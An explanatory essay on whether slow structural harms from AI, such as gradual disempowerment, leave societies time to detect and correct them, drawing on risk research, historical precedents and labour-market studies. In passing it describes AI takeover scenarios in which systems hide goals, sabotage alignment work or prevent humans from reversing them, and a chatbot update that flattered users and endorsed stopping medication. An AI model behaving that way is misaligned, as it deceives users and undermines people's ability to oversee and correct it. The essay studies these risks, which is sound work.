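# Whether slow structural harms from AI leave society time to correct them

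## What are slow structural harms from AI, and what would it take to correct one?

Slow structural harms from artificial intelligence (AI) build up over years as firms, governments and households, each for sensible reasons, hand more work and judgement to machines. No single malfunction or attack causes them. Researchers disagree about how far such harms could go and whether societies would notice and reverse them in time.

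An imaginary benefits office shows how a slow structural harm can develop. In the first year, the office buys software that sorts incoming claims. The next year the software also checks payslips against tax records, and the year after that it drafts decision letters for caseworkers to read and sign. Every purchase saves money and shortens the queue. Experienced caseworkers retire, and the office hires few replacements because there is less work. After ten years, the remaining staff can run the software, but none of them can work out without it whether the office owes money to a claimant who disputes a decision. If the software has started rejecting people with irregular earnings, the staff are poorly placed to notice. An inquiry would struggle to identify a bad management decision, because each one was reasonable at the time.

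### Accidents, misuse and structure

Policy discussions have mostly divided the risks of AI into accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses a system unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a single agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. They consider the accident or misuse view adequate when changing one agent's behaviour would greatly reduce the chance of harm. In many situations, though, the risk would stay about the same, and it is then more useful to ask what conditions made the harm likely than what triggered it. For example, if one manager at the benefits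 office had refused the software, a successor with the same budget would probably have bought it.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Although the trains ran as their designers intended, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped to start the war and widen it.

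Incentives also affect how machines behave. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

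The Uber case could also be classed as an accident, which is a real weakness of the scheme. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that the categories overlap, and that reserving "structural" for risks where structural causes matter most leaves a vague boundary. A rough definition is enough for the question of correction. A structural harm arises from the way many actors' reasonable uses of AI change incentives and institutions, not from one malfunction or one malicious user, so dismissing or arresting someone would not fix it.

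Structural harms can happen quickly. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example, better tracking of nuclear missiles and submarines could tempt even a defensive state to escalate first in a crisis. Interacting automated systems can also fail within seconds, before anyone can step in.

### The contrast with a sudden takeover

In the more familiar picture of AI catastrophe, a capable system hides goals its makers did not intend, then suddenly seizes a decisive advantage over humanity. That story has an identifiable adversary and a moment when things go wrong.

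*What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is an early statement of the alternative. Its first half distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from the goals people actually hold. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading a voter is easier to measure than helping that voter work out what is true. Machine learning searches through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a measured score, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal. In the essay's account, police forces reduce complaints at first by policing better, and eventually by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. Companies raise profits at first by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them.

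In Christiano's story, people manage for a while to spot the failures, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. As the system grows more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that work to the same trial and error, aimed at another measurable target. Reform movements arise but push in poorly chosen directions. States that slow down sharply fall behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion stays divided, partly because people really are getting richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when a consensus forms that things have gone wrong.

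Carl Shulman, in a comment on the essay, doubted that a society could stay in this middle condition for long. He argued that people with AI fairly well aligned with their wishes would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the manipulation, while people who had lost the power to reverse such things would go on to lose nearly everything. Christiano held to the scenario but conceded that the whole phase might look quite brief to an onlooker. "Slow" in this literature therefore means that the loss is incremental, not that it will necessarily take decades.

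The two pictures also overlap. In a talk titled *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Such a world would resemble the benefits office on a larger scale, and a takeover would be far easier there.

### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of the slow scenario is the hypothesis that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out in six claims:

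1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems now produce outcomes that broadly satisfy human preferences, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways: explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
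4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so a drift in one can worsen the drift in others.
6. If many of them drift together, people are likely to end up disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. At the extreme they might be unable to secure their own survival.

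Implicit influence is the less familiar half of the second claim. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, whether or not they ask. If its taxes came from AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to do so or to give them representation. On a smaller scale, a caseworker who finds a rule cruel may apply it slowly, complain to a superior or quietly help a claimant get around it. Replacing the caseworker with AI removes that resistance without anyone having voted to remove it.

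Kulveit and colleagues remark that this implicit support is hard to appreciate because no one has ever seen it absent. Even the worst regimes in history relied on people, which gave their subjects some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet basic needs. The lack of a counterexample explains why people might underrate the danger, but it also means that history offers no clean test of the third claim.

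The authors then consider the obvious objection that humans would notice and coordinate to stop it. They answer that this might not happen, because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Suppose voters try to use the state to protect human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers have both the motive and the money to influence legislators and public opinion. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on further influence. Decision-makers who resist lose their places to those who do not. This answer is mostly about coordination and only slightly about noticing. On this account, the public could see clearly what was happening and still fail to stop it.

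The argument is based on incentives, which indicate the direction of change but not its speed. It also assumes that AI progress continues without interruption, a premise that *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds in all of them. A long pause in progress, whatever its cause, would give institutions time to catch up. In a related hypothesis, Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, many smaller harms weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse. By October 2026, gradual disempowerment had reached general news audiences through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem".

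### What correction requires

Optimists reply that these harms are visible and reversible, so elections, courts, markets and protest will correct them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that delegation to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep real decision rights, ways of replacing the machines, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The optimists have a point about the burden of proof, because a pessimist who claims the disempowerment would be permanent has to explain how each of these stops working.

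The optimist's reply, however, relies on correction, meaning a deliberate change in law, markets or behaviour that stops or reverses a harm. Correction depends on six things, and the benefits office could fall short on any of them.

- Someone detects the harm and traces it to its cause. Refusals have gone up, but the economy has also weakened and parliament has changed the rules, so the software is one suspect among several.
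- People want the harm undone. Claimants who have never dealt with a caseworker may regard an instant, unexplained refusal as simply how benefits work.
- Undoing it is possible, which here means finding people who can still judge a claim or can learn to.
- Those who want the change have the power to insist on it. Caseworkers could once have gone on strike, whereas the few who remain would hardly be missed.
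- Rivals act together. A region that returns to human assessors pays more per claim than its neighbours, and its treasury will point this out every year.
- Institutions act before the chance has gone.

The items on this list need not be met in order, and correcting some harms takes fewer of them. An office with its own budget and no competitors, for example, can skip the fifth. But strength on one item rarely makes up for failure on another. Perfect statistics on wrongful refusals do not help if no one is left who could decide the claims properly.

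*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar breakdown based on control theory. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The failures it lists apply readily to slow structural harms: indicators that lag behind events, paralysis over what to do, and action at the wrong moment. The paper adds that control is always relative to somebody. For example, a finance ministry may control the benefits budget while claimants have lost any way to get an error corrected, and the two will disagree about whether there is anything to correct.

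On the item about rivals, Zwetsloot and Dafoe say a collective norm requires a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and political means of punishing those who cross them. Within a country, legislatures and regulators can provide much of this. It is harder between states because no authority stands above them, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that states sometimes manage it.

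### Degrees of irreversibility

Reversibility is usually a matter of degree, and a harm can become impractical to undo long before it becomes impossible. In the first year after automating its casework, a benefits office could switch the software off on a Friday and reopen on Monday with paper forms. Five years later, it would need to spend a couple of years recruiting and training staff while claims piled up. Once the last experienced caseworkers had gone, someone would have to work out how to do the job from old files. That would still be possible, but a minister might well refuse to cover the cost.

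*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) calls one point on this scale the reversibility threshold. Before the threshold, institutions can still find the resources to rebuild lost human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such large and sustained investment, in direct competition with the AI systems, that no institution could rationally choose it. A government that cared enough could in principle still fund it. The threshold shifts with the pace of AI progress, the depth of delegation and how the loss of skill is spread across an institution's layers. Where it lies for any real system is an open research question.

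In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a harsher case, in which people have made some collective system much more powerful than themselves. They then face two obstacles to reversing the change: they have no other options, and the system could stop them. Money and patience can sometimes create other options, by training people or building an alternative, but they do little to prevent the system from stopping them.

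In the conference version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence they fear "effectively irreversible", but "effectively" leaves open how much of the obstacle to reversing it would be expense and how much would be lack of power. Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard, under which anyone claiming that a loss is permanent must explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed. A society's failure to recover by a chosen date does not show that it never will.

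### The timing condition

The last item on the checklist, acting in time, can be written as an inequality. The correction window is the time between the first detectable sign of a harm and the point after which no one can reverse it at a bearable cost. Correction succeeds only if

detection time + agreement time + enactment time + time to take effect < correction window.

The sum on the left is the correction time, and both sides of the inequality are measured from the first detectable sign. Detection time is therefore how long evidence exists before someone recognises it as such. The inequality follows from these definitions and is not a result from the literature. It shows which quantities an argument about "enough time" has to estimate.

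Suppose that in the benefits office, auditors need four years to connect the first odd refusals with the software, politicians argue about a remedy for two years, passing a law takes one, and training new assessors takes four. Correction then takes eleven years. If the last people able to teach the work leave nine years after the first sign, the remedy arrives two years late. Passing the law instantly would save only one year. Paying a few retired caseworkers to keep teaching for three more years would extend the window to twelve years, and the correction would succeed without anyone acting faster.

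Adding up the stages overstates the delay when they overlap, as when an office starts training people before parliament has finished with the bill. Whether a harm is "bearable" also depends on who bears it. Sienicki and Sienicki give a comparable inequality, which they call control lag, for cases where deployed systems change faster than institutions can assess the changes and respond. They caution that such a lag does not by itself show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change, or a developer may hold back deployment until the response is ready.

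Each further task the benefits office automates while people debate leaves fewer staff who know the work. A year of debate therefore adds to the time needed to correct the harm and may also shorten the time available to do it.

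## Why might gradual harms be easier to correct than sudden ones?

A slow harm gives people time to study it, try a remedy and improve the remedy if it fails. A coup or a hostile AI takeover might be over before anyone understood what was happening. Tom Davidson uses this difference to argue for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis.

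### Leaving the work until the harm appears

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would leave society room to respond after it had begun. By then, people would understand the problem much better than they can today, and they could use powerful AI to help solve it, as long as that AI was not severely misaligned (pursuing goals sharply at odds with theirs). If everyone was losing influence, everyone would also have a very strong incentive to act. In his view, preparing for sudden risks is urgent because once AI systems, or a few people using them, are obviously about to seize power, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is seizing power will resist any attempt to stop them. He infers that work on gradual disempowerment can be left for later.

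Davidson is making a claim about priorities, not saying that the harm would be mild. He describes the notes as very rough, the product of a couple of days' thought. But he states openly what many people assume without noticing, that the ability to fix a problem grows along with the problem.

It is plausible that people come to understand a gradual harm better over time. By the fourth year, auditors at the benefits office would know things about wrongful refusals that nobody could have predicted when the office bought the software. But the office would also become less able to repair the harm as its staff retired.

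How much AI can help depends on how well it serves its users. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive as a threat when AI is persistently but only somewhat misaligned, and he doubts that this state would last. He argues that companies would have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. Those systems would either be good enough to keep improving one another or be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar takeover problem. But partial misalignment might persist if people stopped wanting truthful AI, chose products that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and dismissed careful studies that found those products less reliable. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected.

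The incentive argument works best if everyone is disempowered, but Davidson thinks it much more likely that a small group would keep its power while most people lost theirs. In that case, the people best placed to correct the harm would have the least reason to do so.

Some work, such as drafting detailed rules for a system, can wait without much loss because nobody can do it usefully until the system exists. Other work has to be done early, such as recording how experienced caseworkers settle disputed claims, which becomes impossible once they have left. Davidson's inference holds only for work that can wait.

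### Slow adoption as a safeguard

Another reason for optimism is that AI might change society slowly even if the technology improves quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they reject treating it as a new species that must be contained.

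They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often with changes to workplaces, habits and laws. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not produce a sudden change outside it. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how people worked.

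Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of prediction software for decisions about individuals, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution persists. It looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which happens only after someone suspects an infection.

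If harm comes from deployment, people have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call these "points of leverage". A hospital can refuse to buy a tool, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a regulator can demand a trial.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means building the capacity to limit a harm's damage and recover from it before the harm arrives. Their Knight essay recommends measures including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government and support for a free press. They share Davidson's confidence in gradual change but draw a different practical conclusion from it, that much of this work should be done now.

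Narayanan and Kapoor also name exceptions. Social media feeds run on a kind of AI, competition pushed companies towards ever more aggressive recommendations, and regulators were slow to act. They argue that this differs from transport partly because investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute what feeds do to their users. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. They also accept that regulation could come too late if adoption were fast enough, though in 2025 they had seen no example of this in consequential tasks. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

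In the best-known reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool while its doctors type treatment plans into a chatbot on their own. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

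Those numbers are too old to settle how fast adoption is going in late 2026. Even if the lower figure was right, the example of the doctors matters for correction because private use removes several chances to object. When a hospital buys software, there is a contract, a budget line and usually a test, and each gives someone such a chance, but a doctor can consult a chatbot privately without any of them.

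Narayanan restated the thesis in a July 2026 keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but said he was not losing sleep over it, mainly because most obstacles to economic change lie outside the laboratory. Clinical trials take years, professional knowledge is often unwritten, and organisations have to fit new systems into old ones. He expects economic change to take decades even if AI can already do much of the work. However, he and Kapoor had conceded in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement.

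Narayanan's optimism in the keynote also depends heavily on politics. He called a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned. He said preventing it would take policy and hard political work. In the newest statement of the position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further. They say that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, and that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

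That reform faces the same obstacles as the adoption of AI. Slow procurement, cautious managers and outdated laws delay the adoption of a harmful system, which gives society more time to correct it, but they also delay its removal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the problems this causes.

### Backlash

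Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do in response. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, uses only feedback that makes the harm worse and omits negative feedback, meaning responses that counteract a change more strongly as it grows.

He describes several ways such a response could arise. People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not the belief is accurate. If the public blames AI for layoffs that were really caused by a bad business decision, the mistake makes little political difference. Shared beliefs can then give scattered individuals a common cause and lead them to organise. Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, the psychological finding that people who feel they are losing a valued freedom become motivated to win it back.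 He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects in the European Union, China and the United States, because they have different laws, welfare systems and attitudes to state control. A country that moved later could then learn from one that had moved first, although Jedlička gives this point little emphasis.

Several of these mechanisms can also make a harm harder to correct. Jedlička predicts that employees, suppliers and investors who depend on AI companies would form a bloc to defend them. People may grow attached to AI companions instead of resenting them. He also includes lock-in, where an early choice becomes too expensive to reverse. His example is railway gauge. An Act of 1846 set the width of track Britain would build, and that choice remained in place after the dispute over gauges ended.

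His main historical cases are English. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, did not stop factories from using it. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the courts hanged more than a dozen men. Some of the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s were also executed or transported to Australia, but their revolt had more effect. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years afterwards. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that areas near the riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Neither revolt led directly to a settlement the workers would have chosen. Parliament first sent inspectors into textile mills in 1833, two decades after the Luddites,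 to limit children's hours, and this did not bring back the lost trades.

Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of these revolts was often short-lived, and he warns against survivorship bias, or judging the odds only from societies that survived. He also acknowledges that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it attacked. In his more recent and more encouraging example, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. They could stop production by refusing to work, which would be much harder for a workforce that AI had already replaced.

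His critique succeeds against any scenario in which society slides passively into disempowerment. It is weaker against the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect some resistance but think that companies with more money and influence would overcome it. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the backlash would be, and whether it would arrive while people still had the power to penalize anyone. Even a strong backlash might not correct the harm, because a riot can slow a technology without producing a remedy, and public anger can fall on the wrong target.

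### Two slow successes

Ozone depletion is probably the best precedent for the view that slow harms leave time for correction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory. The United States and a few other countries restricted CFCs in most sprays in the late 1970s, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted in that form. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987.

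The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century. Governments then tightened it repeatedly, until rich countries stopped nearly all production in 1996 and developing countries in 2010. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which removed much of the advantage of staying out, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. In a 2023 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

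The treaty to protect the ozone layer came thirteen years after the first warning, and full recovery over Antarctica will have taken about ninety. That was fast enough because the damage could still be corrected over a long period. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer repairs itself once the chlorine declines. Human expertise has no equivalent process, so if a profession stops training people because it relies on AI, the skill does not slowly return after the AI is switched off.

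The United States took longer to make cars safer, even though the harm was obvious. The country recorded its millionth road death in 1951. As the Knight essay notes, people in the early decades of the car did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility. Officials and carmakers mostly blamed drivers. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew attention to how companies designed their cars, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968.

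About 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven in 1966, compared with about 1.1 in 2019. Better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving explain part of the fall. Seat belts did little good until people wore them. Only about one person in seven did in the early 1980s, before states began to require it, and about nine in ten did by the late 2010s.

For half a century, there was plenty of evidence, but people did not agree on who had caused the deaths. Davidson expects understanding to improve as a harm unfolds, and here it did, but very late. The correction made driving much safer but did not make Americans less dependent on cars, because by 1966 they had built suburbs, shops and workplaces around them. If AI follows the same pattern, societies may fix faulty benefits decisions and still be unable to run the benefits office without the software.

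### Two quick corrections to chatbots

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had become excessively flattering. They posted examples of it praising foolish business plans and endorsing decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within about three days. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Before the release, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because test scores and early user trials looked good.

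This correction was unusually fast for a technology because one company controlled the model, ran it on its own servers and still had the previous version. The fault was also easy to detect because the change was abrupt, and anyone could compare Friday's answers with Thursday's. If the flattery had increased gradually over three years, users would have had no such comparison. The case is therefore better evidence about sudden faults than about gradual ones. It also left open how much flattery people want. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested so strongly that the company restored it to paying customers within days.

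Lawsuits have produced slower changes. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls a month later. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. A California law that took effect the same month requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by violations sue.

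By late 2026, the lawsuits had helped change what two large services offered to minors, though legislators and journalists were also putting pressure on the companies. The lawsuits had done less to establish what the law requires, because settlements set no precedent and suits against OpenAI were still in progress. The remedies also focus on children and users in crisis, and an adult who slowly replaces friends with a chatbot has no obvious claim to bring.

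### Why these cases were correctable

In all four cases, people could eventually identify a cause. Chemists traced CFCs through the atmosphere, engineers examined wrecked cars, OpenAI could compare two versions of its model, and the families who sued had records of their children's conversations. Social media, the exception Narayanan and Kapoor concede, lacks this kind of evidence, and so does the benefits office.

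A substitute was also available, or industry could develop one at a reasonable cost. Spray cans worked with other propellants, cars worked just as well with seat belts, and OpenAI could restore the old model. Chemical companies had no good replacements for the chemicals in refrigerators in 1974, but they invested seriously in finding them once they expected regulation. Governments therefore do not always have to wait for an alternative before they act.

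Production was also concentrated, with a few chemical companies making most of the world's CFCs and a few carmakers dominating the American market. AI has some of this advantage. Davidson points out that only a few states and companies lead in AI, which makes agreement among them easier. A rule for the companies that train the largest models could change products that hundreds of millions of people use. But thousands of separate employers and agencies, each with its own budget, make decisions that those companies do not control, such as how many caseworkers a benefits office keeps.

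Having a substitute is the harder condition to meet with AI, because the alternative for much of the work that offices hand over to it is a person who still knows how to do that work.

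## Can slow AI harms be measured and traced to their cause in time?

Governments restricted CFCs and eventually regulated car design after researchers had identified the cause of the harm. With slow AI harms, identifying the cause may take up much of the time available to correct them.

It helps to separate two tasks. Detection means establishing that something has changed, and attribution means showing that AI changed it. An auditor at the benefits office could detect a rise in refusals from a monthly spreadsheet. To attribute the rise to the software, the auditor would also need to know how many claims the office would have refused without it, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers usually estimate such a number from a comparison group:

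estimated effect = change where people use AI − change where they do not.

The subtraction gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed equally without AI, and if AI has no effect on the comparison group. These conditions tend to fail when harms are slow and widespread. If every benefits office buys the software within a couple of years, no comparison group is left. If parliament tightens the rules and the economy weakens in the same years, those changes may affect the early buyers and other offices differently. The most useful records, such as which claims the software flagged and why, may also belong to the vendor.

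### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers have looked hardest for AI's effects in the labour market, where statistics are far better than for culture or government. The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses American payroll records from the company ADP. The paper ranks occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks, then follows employment by age from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its November 2025 version reported a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms.

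The August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. The decline came from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

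The first version of the study appeared in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Detection alone took that long and required a private company's records, because the government's monthly household survey is too small to track such a narrow group reliably.

A year later, the cause is still not fully established. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive facts and say they do not estimate a causal effect. They can rule out some other explanations fairly well. The gap persists when technology firms are excluded, and adjusting for exposure to interest rates barely changes it. It is also largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, which would not be expected if interest rates were the cause.

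Education is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. When the researchers compare occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves, from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. More months of the same payroll data would not distinguish between these explanations.

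The size of the gap is also uncertain. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the ADP records but only about 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the whole economy. The headline figures have also caused some confusion, because successive versions of their paper reported 13%, 16% and 19% using different methods. The shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in about a year when measured the same way throughout.

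### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite one

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Yale Budget Lab found no relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the shift had begun before AI was widespread. The researchers argued in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk. The lab repeated the analysis in October 2026 and still found no connection, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

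Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied recent graduates, the group that seemed most vulnerable. They compared these graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without a degree. They found no statistically significant increase, even after counting graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching for one.

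These results conflict less with the payroll study than they appear to. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in employment among some of them barely changes the total. A graduate who hoped to write software but now works in a shop is employed, and so does not raise the unemployment rate. The null results are still strong evidence against any claim that AI had caused mass unemployment by the summer of 2026.

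Other researchers compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a study for Denmark's central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and measured how far each departed from its own earlier employment trend. By late 2025, employment at adopters had fallen about 11% further below trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap occurred at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff and, as in America, resulted from reduced hiring.

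Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reported the opposite. Among more than 21,000 American firms, those that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% over two years. The study used spending records from the company Ramp. The heavy spenders had already been growing faster than the other firms and were more likely to have venture capital. The Danish researchers dealt with such differences better by comparing each firm with its own past, but they still make no causal claim, because a firm may decide to buy AI and to shrink as part of the same plan.

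The Danish study was possible only because Denmark kept asking firms about AI in 2022, when Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, dropped its questions on the subject. Elsewhere in Europe, the missing year makes it impossible to identify the firms that first adopted AI in 2023. Surveying more firms now would not fix this. AI use among the Danish firms rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues consider the firms still without it in 2025 too unusual to serve as a comparison group. Effects are therefore easiest to trace to AI while adoption is partial, when they are likely to be small, and become harder to trace as they grow.

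### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Companies' own explanations for layoffs may offer a quicker way to trace job losses to AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month.

The count omits the main effect found in the payroll studies, because a firm that stops recruiting juniors has no layoffs to announce. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture the wider effect, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026. In August the bank described the effects as clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

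The count can also be too high. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because it is adopting AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, although as an investor in AI he has reasons to play down its effect on jobs. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so the drop must reflect something else, such as a few large announcements in May or a change in what companies chose to say. Some firms also cut staff to pay for AI, and the count does not separate these layoffs from those in which AI took over the work.

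Counting the jobs that firms never filled requires a guess about how many they would have filled. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report in which researchers extended the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 and found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than that trend implies. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

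A recession would make it harder to tell which job losses AI caused. Goldman's research suggests that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the largest job losses from AI will come when a weak economy could also explain them.

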